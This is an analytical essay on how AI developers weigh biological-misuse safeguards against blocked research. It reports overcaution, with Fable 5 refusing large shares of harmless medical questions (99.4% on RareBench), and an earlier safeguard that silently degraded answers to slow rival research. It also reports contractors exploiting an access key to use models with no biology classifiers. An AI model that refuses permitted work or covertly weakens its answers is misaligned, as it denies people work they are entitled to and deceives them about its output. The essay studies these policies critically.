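Users objected immediately. Willison, a software developer, disliked a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with its maker's goals. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a researcher who builds open models argued that the safeguard protected Anthropic's lead more than the public. The researcher no longer trusted the model for professional work and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it had for biology.

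Anthropic then reversed this policy. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its statement to Wired on 11 June: "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize". From that week, Anthropic would send flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8 and show the user each time.

The complaints worked within two days, but they changed only how the restriction operated. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it entirely. The forum post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called the secrecy a serious mistake but defended the company's right to keep rivals from using the model to build their own. The visible version may block more, since OODA Loop's *Anthropic apologizes for invisible Claude Fable guardrails* reports that Anthropic accepted that possibility in exchange for openness. If it does, the complaints made the restriction both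 broader and easier to measure.

The case is weak evidence about fear of catastrophe because Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hinder competitors. A developer that profits from a restriction can restrict too much even if it counts harms and benefits equally, a possibility that Commey's analysis allows.

This case is better evidence about how complaints begin. The critics were reacting to a passage in a 319-page document, which one reader had found and publicised, not to bad answers they had traced to the safeguard. If Anthropic had left the passage out, users would have had little chance of discovering the restriction, and a weak answer about chip design would have looked like an ordinary mistake. The critics also included prominent AI researchers with large audiences, which few virologists have.

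The same document's vague sentence about filtering the training data, one page before its section on the new safeguards, does not seem to have caused any protest. Readers cannot object to a biology filter if they don't know whether there is one, so complaints can lead a developer to correct a hidden restriction only if the developer first describes it clearly enough for someone to disagree.

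## The biology block in Claude Fable 5

Users could see Fable 5's biology safeguard from the start, so they knew what to complain about. Anthropic loosened it within two months, but mostly for people who were not professional biologists.

### The launch and the withdrawal

Until 9 June 2026, Anthropic had not offered its Mythos-class models, its most capable, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company had said wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. On that date, it released one underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the public version, Fable 5, would pass questions about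 biology and cybersecurity to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Anthropic set the classifier to block far more biology queries than it considered dangerous. It wrote in August that it had "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked" and had expected many false positives. It said the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards.

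The block did not fit well with Anthropic's marketing. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that Anthropic claimed a big lead in drug discovery and scientific research, and that AI researchers protested when they learned that an older model would handle biology and chemistry questions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic planned to give selected researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards, but it gave no clear date for wider access to Mythos 5.

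On 12 June, three days after the launch, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw both models. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* links the order to cybersecurity concerns. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

Fable 5 returned with the same broad biology block, which became a running joke. In The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, one observer jokes that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Users also reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

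### What the block caught

In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence than jokes and complaints of how often the safeguard blocked harmless questions. They put 6,845 questions from eight medical tests to Fable 5, two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5, and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. On the written tests, the three comparison models refused at most 0.4% of questions. Fable 5 refused many more on six of the eight tests.

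| Test | What it asks | Fable 5 refused | Fable 5 correct, when it answered | Opus 4.8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam | 17.4% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| PubMedQA | What a research abstract shows | 20.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exam questions | 12.4% | 66.1% | 52.7% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist questions about scans and other images | 8.0% | 80.2% | 62.3% |
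| PathVQA | Questions about images of diseased tissue | 41.5% | 29.3% | 21.6% |
| RareBench | The likeliest rare diseases, given a list of symptoms | 99.4% | Too few answers | 27.4% (first diagnosis) |

The accuracy columns are not strictly comparable, because Fable 5's figures leave out the questions it refused.

The refusals had no obvious relation to how dangerous the questions were. The study's counts imply that Fable 5 refused about 30% of MedQA's basic science questions but only about 3% of its clinical ones, so "almost all biology" apparently excluded most clinical medicine. Yet the model refused nearly every case in RareBench, which is also clinical.

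Okonkwo and colleagues wondered whether their wording had caused the refusals, since they had told the model that it was a decision support system helping a specialist. They removed that sentence and retried the 1,115 refused cases. Fable 5 refused 1,011 of them again. It refused 99.7% of cases from a collection of mostly severe childhood metabolic disorders, such as phenylketonuria, and 48.8% from a collection where the cases it answered were mostly adult autoimmune diseases, such as lupus. (The paper attributes these rates to the first wording, but the numbers add up only for the second.) The model also treated cases with the same diagnosis differently, answering two cases of Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, and refusing a third.

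It is hard to think of a threat model in which diagnosing phenylketonuria is more dangerous than diagnosing lupus. The researchers had no access to the system's internals and asked each question only once, so they cannot explain the pattern. They note that Anthropic's launch documents described a classifier aimed at dual-use content, such as predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. Either that classifier was blocking content far outside its stated scope, or some other safeguard was responsible. Anthropic later admitted that it had blocked almost all biology on purpose, which makes the first explanation much more likely.

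How much these blocks harm users depends on what they get instead. In Anthropic's own apps, a medical student would get an answer from Opus 4.8. The student would lose very little, because the study's figures imply that Opus 4.8 answered at least 179 of the 222 refused MedQA questions correctly. A specialist asking about a difficult scan could lose more, because the two models' scores differed by about 18 percentage points on those questions.

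People who used Fable 5 through the API, which lets other software use the model, might get no answer at all when a request was blocked. All 1,945 refusals in the study were labelled as coming from Fable 5, with no sign that Opus 4.8 had taken over. A hospital with its own tool built on Fable 5 would have needed to set up its own fallback.

Where the fallback does work, scientists face a smaller problem, because two models may have done parts of the same analysis. IntuitionLabs (2026), a vendor that writes about AI in the life sciences, advises research teams to record each fallback and repeat any analysis with important consequences.

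### The August rewrite

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that in its own testing, biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% across its products. The classifier learns what to block and allow from written rules that Anthropic calls a constitution. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, made new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. People asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology would now usually get an answer from Fable 5, and doctors and nurses would get more help with clinical work.

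A diagram in the announcement sorts requests into harmful, dual-use and harmless ones. It also shows a safety margin, made up of requests that are very probably harmless but that Anthropic blocks anyway in case the classifier misjudges a similar request. The margin was very wide at launch. The August update made it much narrower but did not remove it, so Anthropic still expects some false positives.

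The 85% reduction means that out of every 100 biology requests the launch classifier sent to the older model, the new classifier sends about 15. If the new classifier still catches nearly all harmful and dual-use requests, these made up at most about 15 of the original 100. So at least about 85 of the original blocks were on requests that Anthropic now thinks Fable 5 should answer.

That calculation fails if the new classifier misses many dangerous requests, because then some of the 85 were dangerous too. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't include a miss rate. Anthropic describes both a more lenient threshold and a classifier that is better at noticing subtle differences.

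I doubt the update gave attackers much. An explanation of a cholesterol test is no use to someone making a weapon, and the older model would have given one anyway. The company also repeated in its August announcement that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor, so it still thought the model capable of harm when it loosened the block.

### Professional biologists

Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and promised a separate route for researchers. Requests in these fields now went to Opus 5, a newer model than the fallback used at launch.

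The update therefore helped most where the fallback had already been good enough. Someone asking about a blood test gained little from having Fable 5 answer instead of an Opus model, while a protein designer, who might have gained a great deal, still got the weaker model. The extra ability that would help the designer might also help an attacker, so we can't judge this outcome by its benefits alone. Both B and H are larger for these requests, and we can't tell from the earlier rule which grows faster.

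In its 27 August post *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic offered academic and nonprofit laboratories 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for a year, and grants of up to $50,000 in credits per project. It said that researchers in biology and chemistry would still have to use Opus-class models. It had enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists, which it was setting up with the US government. The post doesn't include their names or number.

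In early September, the Life Sciences Verification Program was open by invitation only to selected American organisations, R&D World reported. By November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, life scientists could apply. The programme covers Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos, and its safeguards allow more biology.

| Who | What changed for them | When |
|---|---|---|
| Selected cyberdefenders | Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted | 9 June |
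| Patients, students, doctors and nurses | Far fewer biology fallbacks in Fable 5 | 7 August |
| First life scientists | Mythos-class models | By 27 August |
| Other life scientists | A chance to apply | By November |

Anthropic could make exceptions before it had a full verification scheme, at least for research it had chosen to support. A grant programme for rare disease research, which took applications until 2 August, let researchers use Opus models, and the company said that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions.

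Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that safeguards on the public version of the newest model still send many biology and cybersecurity queries to less capable models. It tells teams whose legitimate work suffers to apply for verification.

Verified users of Mythos 5.2 must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to check it for misuse. A drug company might hesitate to leave an unpatented molecule on another company's servers for a month. Anthropic is building a system that would monitor the data inside the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, some cybersecurity customers who already have an agreement that Anthropic will keep no data can use Mythos 5.2 on the same terms. Anthropic's page about the model mentions no such exception for life scientists.

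Benchmark scores give conflicting evidence of how much the remaining safeguards hinder science. On a test of scientific work by AI agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered. The gap is small, perhaps because few of the tasks involve blocked subjects. For the design of new proteins that attach to a target, Anthropic reports a score for Mythos 5.2 (85.1%) but not for Fable 5.2.

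Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on the same protein test, 2.5 points behind Mythos 5.2. A verified laboratory with an unrestricted Opus model could therefore do most of this work nearly as well. If that holds for other tasks, Anthropic could help many more biologists by relaxing the safeguards on Opus for them, while keeping Mythos for a smaller group. Withholding Mythos would then also protect the public less than the model's reputation suggests, at least against attackers who can get an unrestricted Opus.

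### What applications can reveal

Verified access can also give the developer a list of people whose work it is restricting, with some evidence of how much they care. Virologists who apply give their name, their institution and a reason for wanting the model. If they just get a fallback from the public block and give up, the developer has only a log entry.

Economists call this revealed preference: inferring what something is worth to people from what they give up to get it. If a laboratory spends 20 hours on an application and an hour of its time costs $75, it must expect access to be worth at least $1,500. If 3,000 laboratories did the same, the combined value they expected would be at least $4.5 million. The true value could be far higher, since this sum leaves out any benefit to patients and the extra time laboratories would have been willing to spend on a longer form.

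The developer learns almost none of this from an invitation-only programme, because laboratories it never invited do not appear as rejected applicants. It can enrol everyone it planned to and see no unmet demand. Opening the programme to applications therefore improved measurement as well as access.

Applications would still undercount some groups badly. A laboratory in Nigeria might never apply because it assumes that an American programme built with the government there would turn it away. A student with an unofficial project has no institution to vouch for it. Others will have switched to a rival model in June and lost interest. Applications may also overstate demand, because an organisation might apply just in case and then hardly use the model.

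To help correct for that, Anthropic could record which requests from approved users the public classifier would have blocked, as in the lottery proposed earlier. If a verified laboratory sent hundreds of such requests a week, the block had been obstructing real work. If most laboratories sent hardly any, demand was smaller than the applications implied. Anthropic could start immediately with people it has already approved, though unlike the lottery, these records would not show what the research achieved.

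To judge whether professionals are getting relief from the block, outsiders would need the number of applications, the share Anthropic approves, the typical wait and the applicants' countries. I could not find this information in Anthropic's announcements. Publishing it would not help an attacker.

OpenAI's special access programme for life scientists is similarly limited. It accepts only select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, after considering their biosafety and security controls. It therefore serves existing customers, whose needs OpenAI could already see better than anyone else's.

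### Fear, complaints or speed

The launch setting fits the view that fear of catastrophe makes developers restrict too much. Anthropic blocked a whole subject, including questions that could not plausibly help anyone build a weapon, and justified this by the harm that misuse could cause. Officials in Weaver's account of blame avoidance likewise prefer a blanket rule to judging each case.

But Anthropic gives a simpler explanation. Its model was ready for programmers before its biology classifier was ready, and a broad block let it release the model without waiting for the classifier. Biologists lost nothing compared with holding the model back, since they would not have had Fable 5 in June either way and could still use Opus. A broad block can be best for society if the only alternatives are delaying the model for everyone or using a narrow classifier that attackers can easily get past.

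Anthropic also had a financial reason to release Fable 5 quickly. The model cost twice as much as the company's Opus models, so every week of delay would have been expensive. People worried about under-restriction describe this kind of commercial pressure, but here it led to more blocking of biology, because the block allowed the company to start selling everything else. The block affected a small group of customers, most of whom could be expected to stay for other work.

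If speed explains the block, it should have loosened once a better classifier existed, and it did in August. Fable 5 had been available for only about six weeks by then, not counting the withdrawal. If fear were the only reason for the block, I would have expected it to last longer, especially since Anthropic still described the danger in the same terms. Fear may still have influenced how wide the first safety margin was. Anthropic has published nothing that shows whether a somewhat narrower block would have been safe enough in June.

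The order in which Anthropic helped users is the best evidence that complaints had an influence. It first helped ordinary users, who far outnumber virologists and whose blocked questions made good jokes. But their requests were also the easiest to recognise as harmless, so a developer that ignored complaints might have done the same.

RareBench offers a way to separate the two explanations. Its cases are harmless, but few people ask about conditions like glutaric acidemia, a rare metabolic disorder, so few would complain about a block. If Anthropic based the rewrite on complaints, Fable might now answer questions about cholesterol and still refuse most of these cases. If Anthropic was instead trying to recognise harmless medicine, refusals should have fallen for both kinds of question. The study seems to predate the August update, since it describes Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Anyone with API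 access could repeat the study on Fable 5.2 for the price of about a thousand short questions.

The slower relief for researchers is harder to interpret. Anthropic would be slower to help them if it gave little weight to unmeasured science. But it clearly gives science some weight, since it was giving away subscriptions and research credits in the same month, and its earlier science grants had gone largely to biology. Free subscriptions also add to its user numbers, so the giveaways don't show how much weight it gives to scientific results that nobody can count.

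Professional requests may simply be more dangerous. Anthropic had to check who was making them, which takes longer to organise than retraining a classifier. The estimate of that danger is still mostly Anthropic's own. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a critique of the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks from Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic let outsiders examine some other risks before release but has disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological ones.

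The comparison with cybersecurity makes me somewhat more sympathetic to the complaint that science gets too little weight. Anthropic considered the same model dangerous in both fields, yet selected cyberdefenders got access to Mythos 5 on the first day, while the first life scientists waited up to eleven weeks. The benefits of cyberdefence are easier to see, because defenders can count the flaws they have fixed. Anthropic had also extended its cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, whereas the biology programme began with selected organisations in a single country.

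There are innocent explanations for this too. Glasswing already existed, so Anthropic could upgrade its members to the new model without checking them again. Companies can also patch their software after a leak much faster than anyone can protect a population against a new virus. The US government helped to set up the biology programme and may have caused some of the delay. Without Anthropic's internal records, outsiders cannot tell how much of the eleven weeks each cause explains.

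Whatever the cause, the restrictions do not seem to have loosened steadily. Anthropic released two more Fable models by November and still blocked much professional biology for the public in both. If months without an incident were making its staff careless, the biology block is one of the places where that should have shown, although five months is a short time.

Anthropic is also an unusual company to generalise from. Its models were among the strictest in every benchmark that included them, and it explained its choices in more detail than its rivals usually do. OpenAI, for example, has published no comparable account of why GPT-5.5 became more lenient between May and July. Developers that explain little might be stricter or laxer for reasons outsiders can't examine.

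### The price of seeming dangerous

The export-control order gave developers a new reason to care about dangers that had not yet hurt anyone. It came three days after launch and kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days, and a company can calculate the financial cost of such an interruption.

If a model earned, say, $30 million a day, 19 days offline would cost the developer $570 million. A restriction that lowered the chance of such an order by one percentage point would be worth $5.7 million to the developer, even if it prevented no attacks. This raises b in the earlier formula, but only for dangers that officials notice.

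The order also gives developers less reason to restrict knowledge than it first appears. Fable 5 already had safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, and the government forced Anthropic to withdraw it anyway. If officials react to what the underlying model can do, adding more safeguards may not help. Anthropic still loosened its biology restrictions five weeks after the model's return, which suggests that it did not expect another forced withdrawal over questions about symptoms and lab results.

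A developer could instead try to make its model seem less dangerous. On launch day, Axios reported Anthropic's finding that Mythos had needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows. Such results help outsiders judge whether a restriction is justified, but they also give officials a reason to intervene. A company that had just lost 19 days of sales might publish fewer such results. It might equally commission the independent assessment that critics of Mythos 5.1 have asked for, in order to reassure the government.

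## What company policies, filings and model reports show

A developer's own documents are the best evidence outsiders have of how it weighs misuse against lost research, although its staff write them for other purposes. A safety policy sets out what the company may do, including when it may weaken its safeguards, but doesn't prove that it has done so. A prospectus, which a company must file before it sells shares to the public, lists what could cost investors money, so it covers harm to outsiders only if the company might end up paying for it. Model reports show which tests a developer runs. All of these documents help the company's image, so an embarrassing admission is usually better evidence than a reassurance.

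### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself permission to weaken its safeguards if a competitor behaved worse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on risks of severe harm, sets extra requirements for models with dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. If another developer releases a model at that level or above without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the policy, gives four conditions:

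- OpenAI rigorously confirms that the risk has changed.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The basic reasoning is sound, since a block prevents less harm when attackers can easily find a substitute.

The last condition offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of harmful requests, a second careful developer's stop 80%, and a careless rival's stop 10%. If both careful developers had this condition, it would let both drop to 11%. Neither could cite the other's cuts to go lower, because each must stay above the rival it cites, but the least careful developer would still determine how far both could drop. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent such a large drop, and OpenAI itself judges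 whether an adjustment meets it.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever used the clause. Its own conditions require it to announce any such change, and no announcement seems to have become widely known. But its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether safeguards are good enough for a release, and this requires no announcement. Rivals' behaviour could therefore have contributed to the fall in GPT-5.5's refusals of dangerous biology questions between May and July 2026, even if OpenAI never used the clause.

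OpenAI's written rules also treat dangers differently depending on whether they can be measured. The company tracks a danger most closely only if it can test for it and the danger is plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a separate research category with looser obligations, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. It still builds safeguards against high-risk questions about them. But Amazon's trial found material uplift for radiological weapons and none for biology, so the danger a company tracks most closely is not always the one where its model helps most. OpenAI's testing requirement makes under-restriction more likely for hazards that are hard to test.

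In biology, which OpenAI does test, the rules could lead to over-restriction. For each safeguard, OpenAI chooses a measure of effectiveness and a target. Staff then write a report on the possible routes to harm, the safeguards' effectiveness, the remaining risk and any limits of the information, but the list of topics doesn't include legitimate work that the safeguards block. The advisory group says it will try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is much vaguer than a target for stopping attacks. If staff are judged by that target, Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts too much blocking, unless revenue targets have a stronger effect in the other direction.

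### The pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, used to commit the company to pause if it could not make a more capable model safe enough. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay, version 3.0 removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic replaced it with regular risk reports, outside expert review in certain cases, and a roadmap of goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding. It also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and says these would keep risk low if every developer followed them.

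Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision to Time. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, another critical essay, quotes him as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He described the change as a renewed commitment to safety, arguing that one company's pause achieves little while the others continue.

The critics think Anthropic kept its promise only while it had little to lose by keeping it. The company was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it. They object that Anthropic replaced a rule that could have prevented a release with one that only requires documenting it. The timing gives their view some support, but it also fits Kaplan's explanation, because competition became much fiercer in those years.

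Kaplan's argument is weaker for biological misuse than for the AI race in general, because an attacker can already choose the most permissive model on the market. If Anthropic paused, attackers who cannot get past its safeguards would be no better off. Those who can would have to wait for a more capable model, as would legitimate researchers. Anthropic would also lose revenue and influence over the industry, and these losses are a better reason for not pausing on its own.

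Anthropic's later conduct doesn't suggest that it dropped the pledge in order to loosen its biology safeguards. Four months after dropping it, the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. In November, it also delayed training its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the delay will last until at least January and is meant to address safety and security concerns.

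A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, based on the company's prospectus, that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The delay is only weak evidence against that conclusion, because OpenAI had reportedly paused training its most capable models that autumn, so Anthropic had less risk of falling behind than in an ordinary year.

Anthropic's policy now has a rough counterpart to OpenAI's clause. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on dangers that other companies' systems already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, must also approve it. OpenAI's clause relies instead on telling the public.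 Sharma asks whether such arrangements would survive a delay that made the company miss its revenue target.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, explains that the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors are formally required to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct materially affects. Those people could include both future patients and victims of an attack, which would bring a and b in the earlier formula closer to 1.

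Outsiders would struggle to enforce this balance. Sharma points out that outside shareholders can enforce the trust's agreement only if they have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year. A virologist whose work the company blocks has no comparable way to enforce it.

The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus is unusually long, at 69,800 words compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The length is poor evidence of how much weight Anthropic gives to danger, because lawyers may write more about unfamiliar technologies. The next-longest risk section in the comparison, at 50,400 words, is from the quantum computing company Quantinuum.

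Anthropic tells investors that safety can cost it sales. According to Sharma, the company writes in its IPO filing that it assesses models before each release and may then delay a model, limit access to it or withhold it from general use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) reports that the company says its safety decisions involve commercial goals and competitive pressure.

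One safeguard, retaining data to check for misuse, may already have hurt Anthropic's revenue. Mowshowitz lists problems with data retention for the Fable models, which Anthropic discusses in the filing, among the reasons the company struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. He also blames disappointing models and a strong rival, so it is unknown how much of the slowdown came from retention.

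EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also warns that a harmful event could bring lawsuits and regulatory action, damage its reputation and drive customers away. Nolan quotes the company as saying that misuse in fields such as biology "could result in even greater harm" than recent cyberattacks. Caution also has political risks. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks its views on safety might attract hostile or disproportionate regulation.

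These warnings include no figures, so they don't show whether Anthropic expects to lose more from its safeguards or from an incident. Even if an incident would cost more, preventing it might not pay. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion, or $90 million a day. Sharma suggests that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. If the delayed model would have added 10% to revenue, the delay would cost about $810 million. An incident that drove away 5% of revenue for a year would cost twice as much, about $1.6 billion. But the company would profit from the delay only if it lowered the chance of the incident by more than about 50 percentage points, which is far more than the extra testing is likely to achieve.

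If the incident would instead destroy a company worth $1 trillion, lowering the incident's probability by less than 0.1 percentage points would justify the same delay. Two companies with the same test results can therefore make opposite decisions if one expects such an incident to cause a bad year and the other expects it to destroy the company.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but not to everyone else. Chakravorti proposes a separate public risk statement and has assembled a register of 103 AI risks that could inform it. The examples include a person in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud algorithm and a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on AI.

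This would only partly correct the unequal measurement, because such a statement would probably leave out patients who went without a treatment because nobody developed it. A company that had to publish the harms it caused, but not the benefits its restrictions prevented, might even restrict more than before. A better statement would also estimate how much legitimate research the company's safeguards had delayed.

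Mowshowitz makes a different criticism, that Anthropic wants to look like a normal company and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is plausible, because the filing is meant to sell shares and a company that planned to give up sales for safety would have a reason not to emphasise it. The filing is therefore weak support for the under-restriction view.

### Eleven months without a classifier

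Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026 contains much stronger evidence. The report, which the company published a week after loosening Fable 5's biology classifier, disclosed an unrelated failure that The Next Web describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic pays outside contractors to test its models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms these contractors used. Roughly 50,000 people had access, the vast majority of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors, and many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic plans for.

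The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review. Staff could find those conversations later only by going back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic then had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
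|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | The Next Web gives no figure |
| Deliberate attempts to find weaknesses, known as red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is reasonable, since building a weapon requires many correct answers.

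However, the review has a weakness, which is that staff only sampled the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. An attacker in that role could ask about weapons all day as part of the job. Staff found nothing in the 30 transcripts they sampled, but that is compatible with a problem in almost one in ten, or about 35 of the 378. The result also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

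No harm is known, and there probably was none. Anthropic still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", because its February report had not considered the contractor platforms. It also said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

### Faults that nobody reports

A user whose harmless question is blocked has reason to complain, while a contractor who gets an answer does not. If companies find their mistakes through complaints, missing safeguards are likely to last longer than excessive ones.

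| Fault | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| No biology classifiers on contractor platforms | About 11 months | Anthropic discovered it |
| Contractors using Anthropic's models with an access key they should not have had | Several weeks | Someone outside the company reported it |
| Almost all biology blocked in Fable 5 | About two months | Anthropic retrained the classifier |
| Ordinary academic work blocked on ChatGPT, according to a user on OpenAI's forum | At least a year | It had not ended when the user posted |

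The access key case, which The Next Web also describes, is the closest comparison because it involved the same company and platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get the key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, with no blocking biology classifiers. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, which shows that it could fix a dangerous gap quickly if somebody reported it.

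Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the forum user's experience shows that a complaint can go unanswered for longer than the contractor gap lasted. The block in Fable 5 was also deliberate, whereas the gap that left 50,000 people without safeguards was an accident, not a decision by Anthropic to put biologists' convenience ahead of the risk of an attack. The cases do support the narrower claim that a fault can last a long time if no one has both a way to notice it and a reason to report it. That would apply equally to an overly broad data filter that virologists cannot see.

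A developer can reduce this problem without waiting for complaints by sending a known dangerous test question through every route to its models each day and alerting staff if the question gets an answer. With daily checks, a silent fault that begins at a random time would go undetected for about half a day on average, compared with six months if the developer checks each route once a year. The same system could also send harmless virology questions and record how many are blocked.

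It's unknown whether other developers have similar gaps. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly to prompt them to check, but according to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards. Developers have a legal reason to keep quiet. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic has warned investors that its public statements about AI risks could be used against it in court.

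### What the companies undertake to publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both say what they will publish about their most capable models. The table compares the public disclosures listed in OpenAI's framework with the contents of Anthropic's model and risk reports, as described on its transparency page (last updated in July 2026).

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Test results in each tracked category | Results of safety tests and red-teaming |
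| Protection against misuse | Information about safeguards on models above the High level | Threat models and the measures taken against them |
| The decision to release | The reasoning behind it | An overall level of risk and whether to go ahead |
| Harmless requests blocked | Not listed | Not listed |
| Professional research delayed or prevented | Not listed | Not listed |

Both companies list three subjects that concern hazard, and neither lists over-refusal or lost research. Their published results are less one-sided. Anthropic's reports on the Fable models include some false positives, though by its own narrow definition, and the company has published scores for protein design. But measurement can still lean heavily toward danger. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Mythos 5 contains at least five measures of biological or chemical danger: a virology test, two trials of attack planning,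 ratings by expert testers and the exercise on protecting crops. Anthropic treated the time that biologists saved in the crop exercise only as evidence of danger.

The transparency page does describe Anthropic's support for science. The company has committed $200 million in grants, credits and technical help over four years to a partnership with the Gates Foundation, which includes research on vaccines for polio and HPV. That figure doesn't measure what science loses when Anthropic's classifiers block a request. Chakravorti similarly complains that the company's public benefit disclosures describe effort instead of results.

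A company can measure hazard carefully and still loosen its rules. In its August risk report, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic concluded that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

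The new wording may better describe what makes a model dangerous, since a textbook can also help significantly. But it is harder to meet, and Anthropic adopted it when its models were close to meeting the old wording or already met it. The crop exercise suggested that the model can replace a specialist, which bears directly on the new wording, although six biologists are too few to settle the question. Someone who fears under-restriction could reasonably ask what result would have been enough to meet the new wording.

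Outsiders cannot easily check such judgements, because Anthropic decides what to leave out. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic let a copy of Mythos 5 read internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. The model's review described the part on misaligned AI as largely faithful but called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticised the complete redaction of an important incident. Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair but published the report anyway. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of these reports but has not yet done so.

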